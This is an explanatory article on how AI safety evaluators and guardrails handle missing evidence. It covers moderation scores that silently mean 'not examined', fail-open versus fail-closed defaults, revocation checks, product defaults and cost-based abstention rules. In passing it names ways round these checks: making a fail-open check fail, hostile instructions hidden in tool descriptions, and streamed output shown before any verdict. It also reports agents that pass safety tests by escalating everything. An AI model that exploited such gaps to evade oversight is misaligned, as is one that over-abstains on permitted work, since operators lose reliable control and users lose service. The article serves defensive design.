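# Needs-context verdicts in AI safety assessment: what to do when the evidence is insufficient

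## What a safety verdict says and how evidence goes missing

A safety evaluator is any person or system that judges whether a piece of content, an action or a model is safe. It can be a classifier that scores forum posts, a rule engine that checks an AI agent's commands before they run, a language model that grades another model's test answers, or a human moderator. One common kind is a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

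Evaluators make mistakes even with all the evidence, and they regularly lack the evidence they need to decide. A check may time out, an attachment may never reach the classifier, or the full text may not settle the question. The system around the evaluator still has to act, and the right action isn't obvious.

### From input to action

A typical automated evaluator computes a score for an input. Software compares the score with a threshold to produce a verdict, which is what the evaluator reports about the case. The system then takes an action, such as allowing, blocking or holding the content, asking someone a question, or sending the case to review.

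OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that developers call to screen text and images, is a useful example because it returns these pieces separately. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the service, each result includes a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, a true-or-false flag for each category, and one overall flag. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing the model, describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that if many items score 0.3, roughly three in ten of them should break the policy.

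The guide includes a full result for a single frame of a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and OpenAI flags it for violence but not for graphic violence. Developers can set their own cut-offs. *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's page on a wrapper for the service, gives a default cut-off of 0.5 per category, and the wrapper rejects content above the cut-off even if OpenAI hasn't flagged it. At a cut-off of 0.3, the wrapper would also reject the frame for graphic violence.

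At any threshold, the system will allow some harmful cases (false negatives) and block some harmless ones (false positives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. This tradeoff is worse when the scores separate harmful from harmless content poorly, and how well they do so varies a lot even within one product. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Those figures are for text, and the sheet has none for images.

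A safety verdict doesn't determine what action follows, especially when the evidence supports only a verdict of "unknown". OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A flagged post might be deleted, sent to a review queue, or left on the site with a note against the account.

A case can end in "unknown" in two ways. In a check failure, the evaluator returns no usable verdict because it timed out, crashed, declined or produced malformed output. In a needs-context verdict, the evaluator runs but reports that what it received is not enough to settle the case, ideally naming what is missing. Both leave the case unresolved, so someone still has to choose what happens next. When a check fails, the system either lets the content or action through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed), depending on how it is configured.

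An evaluator abstains when it withholds a safe or unsafe verdict because the evidence does not support one. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Suppose an evaluator receives 1,000 posts, abstains on 200 and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong. Its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 5 percent. The 5 percent can look very good even though 200 posts remain undecided, so it means little without the coverage. Whether abstaining was worthwhile depends on how harmful errors and delays are.

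### How evidence goes missing

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) offers useful terms for gaps in evidence. The paper describes a method for writing a "behavior contract", which states what a company's AI agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must decline to decide. The contract lists the evidence that a decision requires, and at run time each item gets one of four statuses: resolved, with a value; empty match, if the lookup worked and found nothing; lookup error, if the lookup failed; or stale. If a required item isn't resolved, the agent must abstain or escalate, and name the missing item. It may never fill the gap with a default such as zero or false.

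Song's test case, a small program that shares out electric power between two data centres, shows why the ban on defaults matters. The demand is 600 kW. Facility B has 400 kW to spare, and the record for facility A is missing. The ordinary version of the program uses a common shorthand that replaces a missing value with zero, so it reports a 200 kW shortage that may not exist. The version that follows the contract returns "insufficient evidence", names facility A and gives no allocation. When Song ran both versions with a verified zero for facility A, both correctly reported the 200 kW shortage. The program contains no language model, and Song states explicitly that this is not a controlled experiment, so the test demonstrates a bug and a fix but isn't evidence that the whole method makes agents better.

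Song's statuses describe lookups. Safety evaluators also run into gaps that aren't lookups at all, and it helps to have an example of each kind:

- The evaluator never examined the input. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio, so a threat in a voice message gets no score, however harmless the text beside it.
- The check failed. In one of Song's scenarios a customer asks whether the review "This product broke on day one, do not buy!" meets the guidelines, and the service that holds the guidelines is down. The review is complete; the rule is what's missing. Song wants the agent to keep the review unpublished, admit that it cannot retrieve the policy and send the case to a person, even if the customer presses for a guess.
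- The lookup succeeded and found nothing. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (the letters stand for child sexual abuse material) recommends that platforms compute a digital fingerprint of each upload and compare it with lists of known material. No match means that the image isn't on the list, and a new image wouldn't be. Song leaves it to the contract whether an empty match counts as a verified negative, since that depends on how much the source covers.
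- The record is out of date. Song's sample contract sets a maximum age of 15 minutes for telemetry. A gate that lets an agent restart a server because nobody was using it forty minutes ago does have a value to go on, and the value may be wrong by now.
- The text cannot settle the question. Take the sentence "They should all be driven out of town." Under OpenAI's definitions it could be hate if "they" are an ethnic group, but at most harassment if "they" are chess players, which is OpenAI's own example of a group without protected status. The evaluator has every word of the sentence, and the answer is in the message before it.
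- Reasonable people differ about the policy. OpenAI's self-harm category takes in content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, eating disorders included. Two careful reviewers could read the whole of a recovery memoir and still disagree about "depicts". Song has at least two experts label a sample independently, and takes lasting disagreement as a sign, usually, of an ambiguous rule that should go back for review.

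Distinguishing these gaps is useful because they need different repairs. A retry may fix a timeout, but it won't help with audio that the classifier can't process. The previous message would show who "they" are, but more context won't settle what "depicts" means, because both reviewers already have all the context.

Many safety classifiers can return only true or false, but other fields routinely record why a value is missing. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specified XCCDF, a common format for security checklists and the results of running them. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* lists the results one scanner reports for each rule in such a checklist: pass, fail, error, "not checked" (the rule contains no check to run) and unknown. HL7's *FHIR Cross-Version Extensions package for FHIR R4 from FHIR R5*, part of a standard for exchanging patient data, is more detailed.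 It has separate codes for a question that nobody asked, one that the source couldn't answer, one that the source declined to answer, a value masked for privacy and a system that doesn't support the field. A doctor who finds a blank allergy entry would respond differently in nearly every one of those cases.

Song draws a second distinction, between three things an agent can do with a case it can't resolve. Abstaining, in the paper's sense, means withholding a conclusion or an action because the evidence is missing, stale or contradictory, and saying so. Escalating means routing the decision to an accountable human or, more loosely, to any more capable evaluator. Clarifying means asking the caller what the request means. An agent told to delete the old backups should clarify if there are two sets of old backups, abstain if it can't read the backup log, and escalate if it knows exactly which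 backups the user means and they are the only copy. Song objects that when systems lump these responses together, nobody can tell afterwards whether the problem was the evidence, the risk or the request.

Abstaining can also be a mistake. Song's grading scheme separates appropriate abstention from avoidable abstention, where the agent declined even though the evidence and authority were both present. A cap on avoidable abstentions prevents an agent from passing its safety tests by escalating everything. When the graders reach no conclusion, Song counts the run as a failure under safety and abstention rules, but under quality rules excludes it from the denominator and reports it separately. An appropriate abstention can also fail to reach the user. In one of the paper's examples, the backend returns "insufficient evidence" but the screen displays a green "Confirmed" card.

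### A zero that can mean two things

Seven of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint accept only text, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's guide states that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories, so a 0 can mean that the endpoint did not assess the image.

Suppose someone uploads an uncaptioned photograph of a placard with a racial slur on it. Going by the guide, the hate score is 0 and the hate flag is false. If someone else posts the words "lovely weather today", the hate score is at or near 0 and the flag is again false. The model checked the weather post for hate and found none, but it never checked the photograph for hate at all. An application that reads only scores and flags will treat the two alike.

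Another field in the result, `category_applied_input_types`, distinguishes them. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the endpoint, defines it as the input types that each category's score applies to. The entry under hate should contain "text" for the weather post and be an empty list for the placard. The June 2026 developer sheet instead describes the field as listing the input types that "triggered" a category, but the reference better fits the war-film result, which lists "image" for several categories whose flags are off.

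Some rows from that result show why the list matters more than the number:

| Category | Score | Input types the score applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.86 | image |
| Graphic violence | 0.38 | image |
| Threatening harassment | 0.0022 | none |
| Self-harm | 0.0011 | image |
| Sexual | 0.00000023 | image |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.00000016 | none |

The unsupported categories in this sample have tiny scores of the same order as the supported ones, not the exact 0 described in the guide. Threatening harassment, which the model did not assess in the image, scores about twice as high as self-harm, which it did assess. The empty list is the only reliable sign that a category was not examined, because a developer who tested for a score of exactly 0 would miss these categories in OpenAI's own sample.

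If the placard is uploaded with the caption "my weekend", the entry under hate should be "text", and the low score applies only to the caption. The safe procedure is to compare what the application sent with what the list contains for each category. Anything sent but not listed was not examined for that category, and the application has to record this itself because the flags have no third value for "not examined".

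Mistakes are most serious for sexual content involving minors, where an upload site might approve a picture because it scored 0.00000016. OpenAI warns in its child-safety guidance that the endpoint is no substitute for dedicated detection. In the newer version of its moderation guide, it tells developers not to send suspected abuse images to this model at all. Approved organizations can use a separate classifier.

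According to *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (2026), developers have been able to request moderation scores in the same call that generates a model's reply since 4 June 2026. The response then has separate moderation fields for the input and the output. If a moderation step can't complete, its field can contain an object of type "error" instead of scores. The developer's code is supposed to check the type before reading the scores.

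An error object contains no score for code to misread. If a failed step returned an empty set of scores instead, plenty of code would look for the violence score, find nothing and substitute 0. That is the same as the data-centre bug, except that here it would publish unchecked text. OpenAI's sample code stops with an exception when it receives an error object, and the newer JavaScript and Java samples also stop if the response has no moderation result at all. The application still fails open if it catches the exception and displays the reply anyway.

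Some omissions don't show up in the result. When a model uses tools, moderation covers the arguments it sends to a tool and the outputs that come back, as long as they appear in the conversation, but it does not cover tool names, descriptions or schemas. It therefore doesn't check for a hostile instruction inside a tool description. Developers can't tell this from the list of input types, where the only possible entries are "text" and "image", so they have to know it from the documentation. Timing can also leave a gap, because the scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the full output is available. An application that displays the words as they stream is acting before there is any verdict.

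### Four answers

Whatever the kind of gap, the system still has to act, and there are four main answers to how:

- Allow the content or action unless the evidence shows harm, because most of what people submit is harmless and they shouldn't pay for a broken check.
- Block it unless the evidence shows safety, because otherwise anyone who wants to do harm need only make the check fail.
- Abstain, name what is missing and ask for it, because the missing evidence often exists and someone can supply it.
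- Block the action and give the agent the reason, so that it can try another way of doing the job without waiting for a person to answer.

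## Letting through or blocking when a check fails

When a content filter's check fails, the system must either let the waiting request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). A coding agent faces the same choice when its reviewer times out, as does a test harness when its grading call fails. In *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an essay on running safety classifiers, Pan argues that every deployed system has already made this choice, and that hardly any team could say which way. The choice usually sits in exception-handling code. If the handler logs the error and continues, the system fails open. If it turns any classifier error into a refusal, the system fails closed, and the engineer who wrote it may never have thought of it as a safety decision.

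### The case for letting through

Most requests are harmless, so a service that blocks requests when its filter fails will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, and its filter fails on 0.5 percent. If the service fails closed, these failures block 50,000 requests a day. If the failures are random, about 50 of the blocked requests are harmful. The other roughly 49,950 come from people who did nothing wrong and cannot find out what to change.

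Requests are more likely to run into a failure when they need more checks. A chatbot that screens both the prompt and the reply makes two calls per request, so about 100,000 requests a day run into a failure. An AI agent that makes 50 tool calls during a job, each with its own check, has a 22 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). This assumes that failures are independent, but they often come in bursts. A filter that goes down completely for seven minutes in a day also has a failure rate of about 0.5 percent, and a product that fails closed is down for those seven minutes too. Pan adds that teams tend to give the guard model a fraction of the main model's capacity, so a surge in traffic overwhelms the guard first and the filter fails when the most people are using the product.

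Large companies have had outages of this sort. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and screens it for attacks. On 5 December 2025, its engineers switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules, which exposed an old bug in the code that processes the rules' results (Cloudflare, 2025). The bug, not an attack, caused the affected servers to answer requests with an error for about 25 minutes. Customers on those servers accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Less than three weeks earlier, a problem with its bot-detection classifier had disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

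The company's remedy was to fail open. If a configuration file is corrupt, the software will log the error and either return to a known good state or let the traffic through without scoring it. Some services will probably let customers choose. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this as a tradeoff between security and reliability, the kind engineers make all the time without always noticing.

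Google reached a similar conclusion after its own outage of 12 June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy record with blank fields crashed Service Control in region after region. Service Control is a component that checks requests against policies and quotas. Google's list of repairs, reproduced on the status page of its customer Ventrata, includes rebuilding Service Control so that it keeps serving requests when one of its checks fails.

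These cases are good evidence that a failed check can do more damage than what it was meant to catch. They are weaker evidence about harmful content, because a bot that slips past Cloudflare for half an hour or a customer who exceeds a quota usually does little harm. The companies' choice therefore suits a spam filter much better than a check on an agent that can move money.

Users may also switch off a filter that keeps getting in their way. A developer whose coding tool freezes every time a security process restarts can uninstall the process, and then nothing gets checked. Failing open at a 0.5 percent failure rate leaves 0.5 percent of the traffic unchecked. If failing closed annoys users who account for even 1 percent of the traffic into switching the filter off, twice as much goes unchecked. How many people would do this has to be measured, and it will differ between a developer who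 controls the machine and a member of the public using a website.

### The case for blocking

The opposite default, blocking, comes from one of the eight principles for designing shared computers in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They call it "fail-safe defaults" and credit it to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access to a file unless a rule grants it, so the designer has to justify letting someone in but doesn't have to anticipate every reason to keep someone out.

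They give two practical reasons. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, and it is safer if those stay closed. Second, when a mechanism that grants permission has a bug, it tends to refuse people who should have access, and somebody notices quickly. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone it should have stopped, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

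A content filter that fails open is an exclusion mechanism. It lets through everything it doesn't identify as harmful, so the product looks the same when the filter stops working, though it may run slightly faster. If the filter fails closed, content needs a "safe" verdict to get through, which is the kind of permission Saltzer and Schroeder call for. Their principle of "complete mediation" is even more relevant because it requires a check on every access, explicitly including during recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a filter is most likely to be missing.

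This argument only partly applies to consumer products, though. An employee who can't open a file will call the administrator, but according to Pan, a blocked user of a consumer product rarely files a ticket and instead rephrases, retries or leaves. Everyone will notice a complete outage, but a fault that randomly refuses 0.5 percent of requests could go unnoticed for months, so a mistaken refusal can be nearly as hard to detect as a mistaken permission. Saltzer and Schroeder also count it as a security violation when an intruder prevents an authorized person from using the system, and they ask for protection that is easy to use, since people will otherwise apply it wrongly.

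Saltzer and Schroeder describe their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review to make sure that any resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. On that reading, a system may fail open if somebody has deliberately chosen that and knows what will get through.

### When the harmful items are the ones that fail

The arithmetic so far assumes that checks are equally likely to fail on harmful and harmless items. The case for blocking is much stronger if they fail more often on harmful ones.

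Suppose a filter catches a share *c* of the harmful items that it manages to examine, and fails on a share *f* of all harmful items. If the system fails open, it misses every item on which the filter fails, plus the usual share of the rest:

missed = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)

A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful items it checks and fails open, meaning it lets an item through when the check fails. If checks fail on 1 percent of both harmful and harmless items, the filter misses about 6 percent of harmful items (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), one percentage point more than if no checks failed. If checks fail on 1 percent of harmless items but 20 percent of harmful ones, it misses 24 percent of harmful items (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05).

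| Failure rate on harmful items | Harmful items missed, failing open | Harmful items missed, failing closed | Failure rate over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 4.95% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 24% | 4% | 1.02% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.10% |

The last column assumes that one item in a thousand is harmful. It barely changes, because harmful items are too rare to affect the total much. An operator watching the overall failure rate would see it rise from 1.00 to 1.02 percent while the number of harmful items getting through quadrupled.

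We can use the same numbers to estimate how many harmless items failing closed would block. Of 10 million items a day, 10,000 are harmful. If the filter fails at random on 1 percent of items, failing closed blocks 100 harmful items and about 99,900 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand harmless items for each harmful one. If the filter instead fails on 20 percent of harmful items, failing closed blocks 2,000 harmful items and still about 99,900 harmless ones, so the ratio drops to about fifty to one. That may still be too many harmless items to block if the harm is rude comments, but it is probably acceptable for instructions to an agent that can delete a company's records.

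The 20 percent is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. Many failures come from the item itself. A long document is more likely to hit a time limit, and an odd one may break the parser. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for a gateway that screens traffic to AI models, lists failures caused by request bodies that the scanner can't parse and audio transcripts with bytes that it can't decode, alongside network trouble. Size limits matter for ordinary security filters too. Cloudflare's firewall used a 128 KB buffer to inspect the body of a web request. When the December outage happened, the company was raising that to 1 MB because applications built with the framework it was trying to protect accept bodies that large by default.

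If the evaluator is a general-purpose language model, it may refuse to discuss the worst material, and the check fails because the software expects "safe" or "unsafe". People may also cause failures on purpose, because a filter that fails open will let their content through.

None of this guarantees that checks fail more often on harmful items. They also fail on long legal contracts and badly encoded spreadsheets, and on some services nearly all the strange inputs will be innocent. But an operator who fails open is assuming that the failure rates for harmful and harmless items are close, and the overall failure rate can't confirm that.

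### Revoked certificates

Web browsers lived for years with a security check that failed open, and the people who built them argued about it in public.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that domain. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) describes the two traditional ways for a browser to find out. The browser can download and search the authority's signed list of revoked certificates, or it can query the authority about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Downloading whole lists at every connection took too long, so browsers came to rely on OCSP.

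When a revocation check got no answer, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway. Browser engineers call this soft-fail, and call refusing the connection hard-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, explained the reasons on his blog, ImperialViolet, in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests sign in on a secure page while blocking every other address, including the certificate authority's, so under hard-fail a guest could not reach the sign-in page. Authorities' servers also go down, and under hard-fail their customers' websites would have become unreachable too. In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he added that attackers would have targeted those servers, since disabling one would have blocked access to many sites at once.

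Langley accepted these arguments, which people now also make for letting an AI filter fail open. He thought soft-fail was the only workable option, but also useless. An attacker must be able to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen key, and can then nearly always intercept the revocation check too and make it fail. In 2012 he compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they work 99 percent of the time but fail when people need them. This is the bottom row of the table above, where the check fails on every harmful case while the overall failure rate still looks fine.

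The checks also had drawbacks. A successful check took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, according to ImperialViolet, and each check revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting.

GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* disagrees, arguing that many attackers can't block the check and that soft-fail stops them. This is true of fail-open checks in general, and Langley himself gives an example. Someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key doesn't control the recipient's network, so a soft-fail check on the signature makes the attack considerably harder. The argument is less convincing for websites. ImperialViolet considers an attacker who can intercept traffic to the site but not to the certificate authority, for example by hijacking the domain name. That attacker can present an OCSP response saved from before the revocation,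 which stays valid for days, or get a new certificate, because authorities issue one to whoever controls the site.

The value of a fail-open check depends on whether the source of the harm can also make the check fail. An attacker using a stolen website key can almost always do this, while someone emailing a harmful program usually can't.

Chrome stopped making these checks by default in 2012. It now relies on lists of revoked certificates that Google compiles and sends to the browser, as described in Chromium's *CRLSets*. A company can turn online checks back on for its own machines, but the setting covered in text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) makes them soft-fail. The lists also omit most revocations. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent lists include about 35,000 of the four million in force, or about 1 percent.

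Firefox went further with a new system, CRLite, which compresses all the revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Firefox stores this data on the user's machine, updates it every 12 hours and checks it at every new secure connection, without telling anyone which site the user is visiting. Mozilla switched CRLite on for all desktop users in version 137, and announced that version 142 would stop making OCSP queries for ordinary domain-validated certificates. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) adds Android from version 145. In APNIC's browser tests, however, Safari and Firefox both still make OCSP queries. The Firefox result is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's announcement, unless the test used an older version or another type of certificate.

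Engineers tried a hard-fail design. A site owner could request a certificate with an extension called Must-Staple, which instructs the browser to refuse the connection unless the site itself supplies a recent OCSP answer. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, reports that the extension never won wide browser support, that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested it, and that popular web servers handled the answers in ways that risked serious downtime. Let's Encrypt dropped the extension and scheduled its OCSP servers to shut down in August 2025. According to APNIC, those servers were handling about 340 billion requests a month at the start of that year.

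Let's Encrypt now also offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. Its *Upcoming Features* (2025) explains that these expire so soon that they need no revocation information. They are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* quotes Let's Encrypt as saying it has no plan to make them the default.

Browser makers mostly avoided the dilemma by making the check hard to break, and left the default for a failed check largely unchanged. When the list of revoked certificates is already on the user's machine, an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking one query at the right moment. ImperialViolet points out that the attacker would have to block every update from the moment of revocation. The drawback is that the local copy may be some hours out of date.

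An AI filter can use this approach only in part. A platform can keep a copy of a list of revoked certificates or fingerprints of known abuse images because those lists are finite, but nobody can list in advance every threat that someone might write. The platform can instead run a smaller classifier on its own machines, which keeps working during a network failure, though it may be less accurate.

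### What products do by default

Current security tools for AI systems disagree about the default, and also about what to call it.

Cisco's *Fail modes*, the documentation for its DefenseClaw tool, treats two kinds of failure separately. DefenseClaw inspects a coding agent's actions before they run by sending them to a local gateway. If the gateway is unreachable, the tool allows the action with a warning, unless an operator has turned on a setting called strict availability. Cisco reasons that stopping a developer's work because a process restarted is worse than a short gap in inspection. If the gateway's answer is unusable because the JSON is malformed or the action field is missing, a second setting applies. It also allows the action by default, although Cisco says that such a failure probably means a misconfiguration that operators should hear about.

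Cisco recommends blocking on both kinds of failure only for regulated systems with several tenants, where no inspection may be missed. Even its "strict" profile for a single-tenant production system lets actions through when the gateway is down. The configuration file may also still have the older fields `claude_code.fail_mode` and `codex.fail_mode` set to "closed", but the scripts that do the checking ignore them, so an operator who sees "closed" could be running a system that fails open.

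Mend's *Error handling* documents a library of guardrails, which are checks that run before or after a model call. If a guardrail crashes, the request continues by default. Mend calls this "fail-safe", which is nearly the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by the term. It calls the stricter mode, which raises an error, "fail-secure". Anyone comparing products has to check what happens to the request rather than rely on the label.

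cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin that connects an AI agent to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. This one blocks by default. It also refuses to start in a configuration that combines failing closed with letting the model decide whether to scan. If the model skips the scan, no scan fails, and so the fail-closed rule has nothing to act on.

Since version 0.11.0, API7's gateway has blocked requests by default when a guardrail's backend is unavailable. Earlier versions let them through. For most guardrails, operators can set the failure behavior separately for inputs and outputs, so a company could let unchecked prompts reach the model while holding back unchecked replies. As with the plugin, a failure setting has no effect if the check never starts. The gateway never screens its file-upload routes, whatever the settings, and its usage records don't show that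 the check was skipped.

| Product | Default when a check fails | What the failure leaves in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Allow | A warning, plus a log entry if the reply was unusable |
| Mend guardrails | Allow | `execution_failed` is true, `enforcement_triggered` is false |
| cdot65 plugin for Prisma AIRS | Block | A "block" of severity CRITICAL, in the category "scan-failure" |
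| API7 AISIX | Block | A named cause of failure, for blocked and released traffic alike |

The right-hand column matters to anyone who reads the records later. An application that reads only Mend's `enforcement_triggered` field will treat a crashed guardrail as a clean result, just as one that reads only OpenAI's hate score will treat an unexamined photograph as harmless. The Prisma plugin can cause the opposite mistake. Its detection fields are all false because it detected nothing, but a dashboard that counts critical blocks will show a network outage as a surge in serious attacks. API7's record is the most useful of the four because it records the cause of the failure separately from the action that followed.

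### Between open and closed

When a check fails, the system can usually take another step before deciding whether to let the request through or block it. Retrying the check takes the least work. If failures are independent and affect 0.5 percent of requests, one retry cuts the 50,000 daily failures to 250. Retrying won't help during a full outage, and it adds load to a classifier that may be failing because it is overloaded.

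Retrying also changes the mix of remaining failures. In the example with 99,900 harmless and 2,000 harmful failures a day, suppose nine in ten of the harmless ones were chance timeouts that a second attempt clears, while 1,900 of the harmful ones fail every time because of their length or format. After the retry, about 10,000 harmless items and 1,900 harmful ones remain, so the ratio of harmless to harmful falls from about fifty to one to about five to one. These numbers are also invented, but the ratio falls whenever harmful items are more likely to fail persistently. The case for blocking is therefore stronger after a retry, and a system that fails closed at the first timeout blocks many people unnecessarily.

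If a bad update causes the failure, the system can keep using the previous version. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and reported in 2026 that it now does so wherever possible. If its bot detector receives data it can't read, it rejects the new data and keeps using the old. It fails open only if the old data is missing. For other components, the company chose whether to fail open or closed for each failure, depending on whether reduced service was better than none.

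A simpler backup check is another way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Pan suggests matching text patterns, reusing earlier verdicts on repeated prompts, or running a smaller local classifier. In the example where the main filter fails on 20 percent of harmful items, a backup that catches only 60 percent of those would cut the total missed from 24 percent to 12. The gain depends on whether the backup avoids failing for the same reason as the main filter. A keyword filter that runs on site keeps working during a network outage and can read a document of any length, but a smaller guard model with a shorter input limit will fail on any document that was too long for the larger one.

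An agent can also keep running with fewer permissions. When the Prisma plugin records a failed scan, one of its components blocks tools marked as sensitive and tools that write or edit files. Another adds a warning to the model's context to treat the input with extreme caution. The tool restriction is more reliable because it works whether or not the model follows the warning. For many jobs, it causes little disruption, because the agent can still read files and draft a plan until the scanner is working again.

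The default can also depend on how bad the harm would be. Pan recommends setting it separately for each part of a product, by comparing how bad a missed harm would be with how bad a false outage would be. A coding assistant whose output filter mostly catches accidentally exposed passwords might reasonably fail open for ten minutes, but a chat service used by children should not. The ratios above give a rule for this comparison. If the check fails on fifty harmless items for every harmful one, blocking is worthwhile when one missed harm is worse than fifty mistaken refusals. Whether the harm can be undone matters a lot here, since a moderator can remove a bad comment an hour later but can't reverse a bank transfer so easily.

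A rule based on severity, such as "fail closed for threats, fail open for spam", doesn't work when the classifier times out before labeling the item as spam or a threat. The system has to determine severity from information available without the classifier, such as which tool the agent is calling or whether the upload is an image.

The rule also requires an estimate of what share of the items whose check failed are harmful, which operators can get by having people review a random sample. If 10 out of 500 are harmful, the share is about 2 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 4 percent. That is accurate enough to distinguish a ratio of fifty to one from a thousand to one. When a system fails open, operators can draw this sample only if the system keeps the items it let through and marks them as unchecked.

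## When abstaining costs less than deciding

An operator may sample the unresolved items and find that about 2 percent are harmful, but they still have to allow or block each one unless there is a way to learn more about it. Learning more has drawbacks, such as taking up a reviewer's time or delaying the user. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the item is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The basic calculation dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read print.

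### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studies machines that read characters from documents such as checks, where worn print and electrical noise can make a 3 look like an 8. Chow's ideal machine has one channel for each character and another for rejecting a character it can't read. The designer assigns a cost to every outcome, and the machine minimizes the expected cost. For designers who couldn't assign costs, Chow suggested fixing the share of characters rejected and minimizing the errors on the rest. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises.

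In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of *c*. If the machine's best guess has a probability *e* of being wrong, guessing has an average loss of *e*, so the machine should abstain whenever *e* is greater than *c*. For a safety evaluator that can allow or block, and a probability of harm *p*, the best guess is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The evaluator should therefore abstain when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it allows below 0.2, blocks above 0.8 and abstains in between. If *c* is above 0.5, it never abstains, because its best guess is wrong at most half the time.

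Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on the share of cases this rule can send to reviewers. The evaluator abstains only when its best guess would have at least a probability *c* of being wrong, so the share of cases it abstains on can't exceed the error rate it would have if it decided every case, divided by *c*. If that error rate is 5 percent and *c* is 0.2, the evaluator abstains on at most 25 percent of cases.

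Abstaining can also reduce errors that better training can't. If the same sentence is a threat in one conversation and a joke in another, any classifier that sees only the sentence and has to decide will make some errors. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) shows that a classifier can get below this rate by leaving some cases undecided. In a model with two bell-shaped groups of cases, a classifier that never abstains needs the groups to be a certain distance apart to meet a very strict error target. A classifier that can abstain meets the same target with very few abstentions, as long as the groups are more than half that distance apart.

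### Unequal costs

The simple version treats a missed harm and a wrong block as equally bad, which is rarely true in safety work. Suppose instead that a missed harm costs *M*, a wrong block costs *B*, and asking for more information costs *A*, including the delay. Suppose also that the system holds the item while it waits and that the answer is always right. With *M* = 100, *B* = 5 and *A* = 1, the expected costs are:

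| Action | Expected cost | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.30 | *p* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | *pM* | 0.50 | 5.00 | 30.00 | 90.00 |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*B* | 4.98 | 4.75 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask | *A* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when *A* is less than *pM*, that is, when *p* is above *A*/*M*. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when *A* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* is below 1 − *A*/*B*. With these values of *A*, *M* and *B*, asking has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between 0.01 and 0.80.

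A system that can only allow or block should block when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* is above *B*/(*M* + *B*), or 0.048. With these values of *M* and *B*, it should therefore block even posts that are 95 percent likely to be harmless. If the system can also ask, it can avoid blocking most of those posts. Asking also helps the operator whose unresolved items are 2 percent harmful, because the average loss per item is 2 for allowing, 4.90 for blocking and 1 for asking.

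Asking is not the best choice at any value of *p* if its expected loss is above 4.76, which is nearly the loss from a wrong block. At *p* = 0.048, allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of 4.76, and at every other value one of them has a lower expected loss than that.

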